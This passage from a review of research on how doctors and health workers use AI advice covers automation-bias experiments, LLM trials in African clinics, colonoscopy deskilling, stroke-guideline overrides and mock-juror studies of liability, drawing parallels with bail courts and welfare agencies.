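Each participant saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had labelled half of them "highly sensitive" to the treatment and half "lowly sensitive". The participant decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient recovered. Recovery did not depend on the label. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the treatment and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the treatment did nothing. At the end, participants rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each kind of patient.

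| | "Highly sensitive" | "Lowly sensitive" | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels when choosing whom to treat, and still believed them after 60 outcomes.

The participants' choices limited what they could learn. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients do without treatment. The second experiment gave them better evidence. An average participant treated 11 "lowly sensitive" patients, of whom about 8 recovered, and left 19 untreated, of whom about 13 recovered. These similar recovery rates should have raised doubts about the treatment, which participants rated as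 almost moderately effective.

Comparing participants' ratings with the correct answer of zero may exaggerate their mistake. Vinas and colleagues define effectiveness as the recovery rate with the treatment minus the rate without it. A physician who took the question to mean how many treated patients recover would answer about 70, which is close to what participants said about the "highly sensitive" group. But this interpretation can't explain why participants rated the treatment about 20 points lower for the other group, where treated patients recovered just as often.

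It is less clear that the AI contributed much to the result, because no group got the same labels from a colleague or a laboratory test. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public whose labels did not explicitly come from an AI, and in the first experiment physicians' attitudes to AI did not significantly affect whom they treated. The result looks more like a general difficulty in unlearning a label. The participants knew nothing else about the patients and had no reason to think that the system was experimental. Vinas and colleagues advise caution about applying the result to real clinics.

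The experiment weakens the hope that feedback alone will teach people when to trust an algorithm. These physicians had prompt and complete feedback, which most doctors never get.

### Language models and written cases

Language models offer a different kind of advice because a doctor can describe a whole case and ask about it. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning on vignettes, although the model alone scored higher than physicians did with or without it.

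The same group's next trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, moved from diagnosis to decisions about care, such as which tests to order and how to weigh a treatment's risks. The researchers randomly assigned 92 practising physicians to answer questions about five vignettes based on real patients, using conventional resources either with or without GPT-4. The physicians with GPT-4 did better, according to NEJM Clinician's review of the year's research. Both trials used a model from 2023. Newer models are much stronger, and even o1-preview, which OpenAI released in 2024, outperformed physicians on some common reasoning tasks, according to Narang, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR.

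MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis. Doctors who used it were no more accurate at diagnosing rheumatic diseases, but they took less time per case.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in which researchers deliberately added errors to the model's advice, whereas the trials above left its errors to chance. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. For half of the physicians, the recommendations for three of the vignettes contained the added errors.

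Physicians who received the altered recommendations scored 73% on average, while the others scored 85%. Only half of their vignettes contained errors, so they probably lost more than 20 points on those. The training evidently did not make them immune, but we can't tell whether it helped because the trial had no untrained group. The trial also had no group without AI, so it shows only how much worse physicians did with bad advice than with good advice. Physicians with no advice might have scored somewhere in between, or lower.

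### Two trials in African clinics

A vignette supplies the relevant facts, but in a clinic someone has to ask the right questions to get them. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested a language model with real patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The model advised 21 community health workers, who have three years of training and often stand in for doctors where there are none.

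A health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan. The model commented on the plan, and the worker could revise it. A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment, so the model's advice never affected anyone's care. The physician then rated the health worker's two plans without knowing which was which. The study covered 660 visits, but the researchers could use the ratings from only 491 because of an early software error.

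The health workers liked the advice and acted on it. They changed their diagnosis for 41% of patients and their prescriptions for 54%. Academic physicians who later reviewed a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and the revised plans were no closer to their own.

The laboratory tests did not clearly support the model's advice either. After seeing the advice, health workers dropped some malaria tests that would have been negative, but added tests for urinary infections and anaemia that came back negative. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

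The academic reviewers and the on-site physicians probably disagreed because a reviewer can judge only what is in the notes. If a health worker never asks about a symptom, a language model can still turn the note into a plan that is more complete and consistent but treats the wrong illness. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms the physician had recorded, its advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

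The health workers were also poor at choosing among the model's suggestions. They followed about a third of the 3.75 suggestions it made per patient, on average, and picked the ones that would bring their plan closer to the physician's only slightly more often than chance. Most of the loss was discrimination loss, as defined earlier, so telling them to trust the model more, or to trust it less, would not have fixed it.

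Because each worker wrote the second plan after the first, some of the changes could have come from thinking again. Rethinking would make the model look better than it was, and therefore can't explain the lack of improvement.

The strongest evidence on patient outcomes comes from a trial in Nairobi, where this time the advice could affect the care of real patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics run by the company Penda Health. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. Half of the officers had GPT-4o built into their record system, where it commented on each consultation without the officer having to request it.

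The researchers followed 9,347 patients for 14 days and had experts judge whether the treatment had failed. It failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had the model and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups of officers worked in different places. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw an officer with the model, while at the Pipeline clinic only 90 of 675 did. If some clinics see sicker patients, the raw comparison is misleading. The adjusted estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures to 1 more per 1,000 patients. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. Only 2% of treatments fail, so there are few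 failures for the model to prevent.

As in Nigeria, the notes improved. Experts who reviewed 2,000 consultations were more likely to approve of the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the record when the officer had access to the model. An earlier study at Penda, Korom and colleagues' *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), covered 39,849 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with an almost identical tool. Doctors also identified those errors by reviewing records, and after the Nigerian result it is hard to know how much such improvements benefit patients.

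The Nairobi officers may have relied too little on good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised its most serious alert, and rated 92% of the model's advice safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. The panel judged the officers' response unjustified in 716 cases, and had rated the advice safe and appropriate in at least 634 of them.

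The tool could be worth having even if it doesn't reduce failures. It cost about 4 cents per patient, excluding the cost of building and maintaining it, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. GPT-4o is far behind the models of late 2026. A better model would give better advice, but that advice would still depend on what the officer asks the patient and types into the record.

### Detection after the AI is switched off

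Doctors who use an AI every day might become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where an AI marks possible growths on the video as the doctor moves the camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

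The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that the doctors performed without the AI. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age, sex and other factors.

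The drop is large enough to matter if the AI caused it, because doctors who find fewer adenomas prevent fewer cancers. But the study compared two periods, and other things changed between them. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with the AI. Doctors who had to work faster might have missed more adenomas.

The colonoscopies with the AI give another reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it three months earlier. Since randomised trials have generally found that such systems increase detection, something else may have lowered detection for everyone, such as a change in the patients or the heavier workload. That would leave only the gap of about three points between colonoscopies with and without the AI, which could be due to the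 help the AI gives.

Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the marks on the screen and searched less actively when there were none. That habit might disappear after a few weeks without the AI. A real loss of skill would take longer to develop and repair, and it would be most serious for trainees who had never learned to search without help.

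To separate these explanations, researchers could randomise doctors to work with or without the AI for a year, then have all of them work without it and track detection each week. Detection should recover over those weeks if the cause was habit, but slowly or not at all if the doctors had lost skill.

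## Which findings carry over from public offices to clinics

Bail judges in Kentucky became more lenient when a state law recommended leniency, although they had no new information about risk. Whether doctors would respond to a recommendation in the same way depends on why the judges did. If the judges felt safer because the legislature shared the blame, a recommendation from hospital software might have little effect on doctors, since no legislature has endorsed it. If the judges agreed because disagreeing took more effort, doctors in any busy clinic should also tend to agree.

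A finding from one setting holds in another if the mechanism behind it operates there and the conditions it needs are present. The conditions are easier to check than the mechanism.

| | Courts and welfare agencies | Clinics |
|---|---|---|
| When the right answer emerges | Weeks to years later, and often only after one of the possible decisions | Within days for some conditions and years for others, and often only if the doctor orders a test |
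| Private information | The police account, or what a caller said about a family | The patient's history, symptoms and examination |
| Mistakes that attract blame | Releasing someone who commits a crime, or leaving a child in danger | Missing a disease, or departing from accepted care |
| Time per case | A few minutes in many bail courts and screening teams | From a quick look at an image to a long consultation |
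| Accuracy of the tool (AUC) | 0.64 to 0.73 for pretrial tools, 0.76 for the Colorado score | 0.85 for the chest X-ray AI, but only modest accuracy for a common stroke score |
| Chance to contest the decision | A hearing or appeal, often after the decision takes effect | The patient can refuse treatment or seek a second opinion |
| Aims besides prediction | Legal duties, mercy, fair punishment | Side effects and the patient's wishes |

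Two settings in the same column of the table can differ more from each other than the columns do. A community health worker in Kano, who relies on a conversation and a few tests, is in some ways closer to a caseworker than to a Swedish radiologist. Medical tools are also not always more accurate than those used in public offices. Gouda (2026), in *Predictors of ischemic stroke and major bleeding among patients with atrial fibrillation*, found that the stroke score in the table, CHA₂DS₂-VASc, is only modestly good at separating patients who will have a stroke from those who won't.

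Patients can often influence a decision while the doctor is making it, and AI may help them do so. In an experiment covering more than 10,000 visits, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026, *Directional AI Advice*) randomly offered patients at a Chinese hospital a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot usually attached warnings to medicines but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation. Only 17% of patients offered the chatbot used it, but the offer cut the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points from 23%. These changes occurred mainly among physicians who said they were open to patients' views. A benefit claimant with a chatbot might sway an official in the same way, but only if the official hears from the claimant before deciding and is willing to listen.

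### Heart attacks that nobody tested for

Selective labels affect medicine too. An emergency doctor who suspects a heart attack can order a test for a blocked artery, but if she doesn't, nobody learns what the test would have found. In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained an algorithm to predict the test's result from patients' records. They found that doctors tested many patients with low predicted risk, who rarely benefited, and left many with high predicted risk untested.

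The untested patients are difficult to assess. A doctor may have skipped the test because she saw something reassuring that the record left out, just as a judge may jail someone because of the police account. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore followed what happened to these patients and found that many went on to have serious heart problems or die. They also compared emergency shifts that test more patients with shifts that test fewer, much as researchers on bail compare lenient and strict judges, and the results supported the same conclusion.

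Medicine has an advantage over bail here, because if an untested patient goes home and has a heart attack, it can appear in hospital records. Those records are imperfect evidence, because the patient may go to another hospital, and the doctor who sent him home may never hear about it.

These doctors had no algorithmic advice, so the study shows how much room there was for improvement, but not whether advice would have achieved it. Better feedback might not be enough, since the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments saw every patient's outcome immediately and still believed the AI's false labels. Feedback alone should help even less in a court or welfare office, where outcomes arrive late and incompletely.

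### Recommendations and flags

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) provide a close medical parallel to the Kentucky records in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. They recruited 438 clinicians and 516 other people online. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

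Some participants decided without AI. Others saw advice from a language model, either as a recommendation ("you should call for police help") or as a flag that the model had detected a risk of violence. Given the instructions, the two forms contained almost the same information. The researchers had also trained one version of the model to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The table shows how much the model's advice to call the police multiplied the odds that participants did so, with 1 meaning no effect.

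| | Recommendation | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Other participants, unbiased model | 2.87 | 1.18 |
| Other participants, biased model | 3.82 | 0.99 |

Recommendations had more influence than flags in every row. For clinicians with the unbiased model, the difference could be due to chance (p is about 0.07 by a rough calculation from the published intervals), but the other three differences are too large to be explained by chance.

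Some of the gap may come from how visible the advice was rather than how it was worded. When the model detected no risk of violence, participants in the flag groups saw no flag, and a missing flag is easier to overlook than a recommendation to send medical help.

The experiment also helps explain the Kentucky result. Recommendations had a large effect even though nobody was going to blame an anonymous participant for a decision about a fictional caller. Protection from blame may add to a recommendation's influence, but it doesn't seem to be necessary.

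This finding therefore has support in both settings, although the clinical support comes from one online experiment on a decision that is only partly medical. Flags protected clinicians from the biased model, but they also weakened the influence of the unbiased one. The calls were fictional and had no right answer, so the experiment can't show which format led to better decisions. An agency has more reason to prefer flags if it suspects its tool is biased than if it has good evidence that the tool is sound.

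### Doctors who depart from a stroke guideline

In the mid-Atlantic bail court, most judges' overrides did harm, but about one judge in ten did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues mention a study of a stroke-prevention guideline as a medical parallel, but that parallel has since become much weaker.

The guideline concerns atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Blood thinners such as warfarin prevent many of these strokes but can cause dangerous bleeding. The guideline bases the treatment decision on a score called CHADS₂, which gives patients one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke.

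In *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022) examined the decisions of nearly 5,800 physicians in the US veterans' health system, who treated about 113,000 patients. After physicians first mentioned the score in their notes, prescription rates fell by 4.9 percentage points for patients with low scores and rose by 1.6 points for those with high scores. Physicians who knew about the score still departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases.

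To test whether these departures were justified, the researchers used data from eight randomised trials to estimate how much different patients benefit from treatment. They concluded that physicians chose patients about as well as a random rule would. Giving the same number of treatments to the patients with the highest CHADS₂ scores would have prevented 14% more strokes for each bleed caused. A guideline that used all the trial evidence on who benefits would have prevented 22% more.

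This looked much like the bail court, but the trials contained little information about which patients the treatment harms. Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion when they returned to the problem in a presentation, *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*. They point out that the patients whose stroke risk falls most with treatment also tend to have a higher risk of bleeding without it.

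In an invented example, treatment lowers one patient's chance of a stroke by six percentage points and another's by three. Without treatment, the first has an 8% chance of a serious bleed and the second a 2% chance. If treatment adds three points to each patient's chance of a bleed, the first patient gains more. If it instead raises each patient's chance by 60% of its starting value, it adds 4.8 points for the first and 1.2 for the second. The second patient then gains more, assuming that a bleed is as bad as a stroke.

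The share of physicians who did better than the CHADS₂ score depends on an assumption about the extra bleeding, and the trials can't show which assumption is closer to the truth. None did better if the bleeding is unrelated to the benefit, but more than 90% did if it is proportional to each patient's existing risk. Both results differ from the result in court, where a small minority did well.

Other evidence suggests caution about strict adherence. Finkelstein and colleagues, cited by Angelova and colleagues, found that physicians and their close relatives are less likely to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they know more. In a randomised trial, a newer set of risk scores did not improve treatment for atrial fibrillation. According to the American Heart Association's summary of the results, *ABC-AF study* (2025), 3.18 of every 100 patients a year had a stroke or died when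 doctors used the scores, compared with 2.67 under standard care (p = 0.12).

The finding about overrides therefore has support only in the bail court and remains an open question in clinics. The stroke research also suggests a risk in studies of public offices. A caseworker may decide not to investigate a high-scoring family because of the harm an investigation could do, but a study that counted only what the tool predicts would record her decision as a mistake.

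### Following advice differently for different patients

Even in public offices, the evidence is mixed on whether officials follow advice more often for some groups of people than for others. The Dutch experiments on teachers produced opposite patterns in two samples, while judges in Virginia were more lenient toward white defendants than toward Black defendants with the same high scores.

The clinical evidence is thin. The closest test comes from the participants in Adam and colleagues' experiment who had the unbiased model, which suggested calling the police equally often for every group. If clinicians had followed that suggestion more readily for Black or Muslim men, they would have called the police more often for them, but they did not. The odds of a call to the police were 0.72 times as high for African-American men as for white men (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 1.04), and 0.98 times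 as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention (0.67 to 1.44).

This is some evidence against a large effect, at least for African-American men. But the summaries stated the man's race and sometimes mentioned that he was a practising Muslim, so participants who wanted to seem fair could easily take care not to appear biased. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name or an accent might have produced more bias.

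Among clinicians who saw the biased model's recommendations, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men. This could happen without selective adherence, because a clinician who follows a biased model equally often for everyone will also make biased decisions.

Albright describes a healthcare algorithm that was less likely to refer Black patients to extra care than equally sick white patients. The company behind it replied that staff were meant to treat its recommendation as only one of many factors. That defence holds only if doctors correct the bias. Hospitals could check whether they do by comparing how often doctors override the same recommendation for Black and white patients. Selective adherence by patient group is still almost untested in clinics.

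### How jurors judge doctors who disagree with an AI

Studies of judges show behaviour that fear of blame could explain, but they don't measure blame. Medical researchers have measured it more directly, by asking potential jurors how they would judge a doctor, but this doesn't show how fear of blame affects what doctors do.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 American adults read about a physician choosing a chemotherapy dose. An AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the physician either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated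 the experiment and added participants from Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries.

| Average rating | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| American adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
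| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for German physicians in the third column, evidently a slip for 6.07.)

Every group gave higher ratings to physicians who agreed with the AI. In the 2020 American results, agreement raised a physician's rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the physician gave, while choosing the standard dose raised it by 0.68. Rejecting unusual advice from the AI gave physicians no clear protection, although legal scholars had worried that the law would punish doctors for accepting it.

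In 2023, agreement added only 0.42 points. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common. The incentive seems to have shrunk instead, although the two studies recruited people through different survey companies, which could explain some of the change.

The effect looks larger when the AI finds a disease that the doctor misses. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged lawsuits against radiologists. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three quarters when the AI had found it. In a case about a missed lung cancer, the share was 65% when the AI also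 missed the cancer and 79% when the AI found it, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025).

A radiologist who wants to avoid a lawsuit has a reason to order another scan whenever the AI raises an alarm, even if she is confident the alarm is false. Kentucky's judges had a similar reason for caution. Patients who have unnecessary scans and defendants who can't pay bail bear much of the burden when radiologists and judges are too cautious.

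These experiments measure what people think of doctors and give no direct evidence of what doctors do. Mock jurors read a short case without hearing from expert witnesses, and most real claims settle before trial, although the likely verdict affects the settlement. Doctors do seem to think about liability. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), one of the ten physicians interviewed said following a hospital's guidelines "protects you from liability". Another worried about the legal effect of documenting whether they had accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cites a report that the body handling negligence claims for England's health service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

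Greater liability doesn't necessarily make physicians defer more to AI. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which physicians use AI too little when liability is moderate, because they fear being sued. When liability is high, they use it too much, because the threat of lawsuits also pushes the developer to make the AI more accurate. Fear of blame may also affect the advice itself. Chen and colleagues think the Chinese hospital's chatbot warned patients about medicines because AI developers want to limit their own legal risk.

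It is plausible that fear of blame makes doctors and judges follow algorithmic advice, but this has not been established for either group. There is good experimental evidence that people blame a doctor more for rejecting an AI's correct warning, but little evidence on whether doctors follow advice for that reason. Studies of courts show that judges follow recommendations, but not that they do so to avoid blame. A hospital could test the claim by promising a random group of radiologists that it would not hold disagreement with the AI against them in internal reviews, then comparing how often they and the other radiologists override it.

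Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a 2026 experiment with 282 mock jurors, again about a brain bleed that an AI had found and a radiologist had missed. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty if they read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% if they had also read it beforehand. A caseworker in a public office who records her own view before seeing an algorithm's score might get similar protection if she later overrides the score, and the agency would gain a record of her judgement without advice.

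An agency could also put the tool's error rate in each file. In the earlier study, half of the mock jurors blamed a radiologist for missing a bleed that the AI had also missed, but a third did when told how often the AI wrongly gave the all-clear. A manager reviewing an override that turned out badly might likewise judge it more fairly if the file showed how often the tool's warnings are false.
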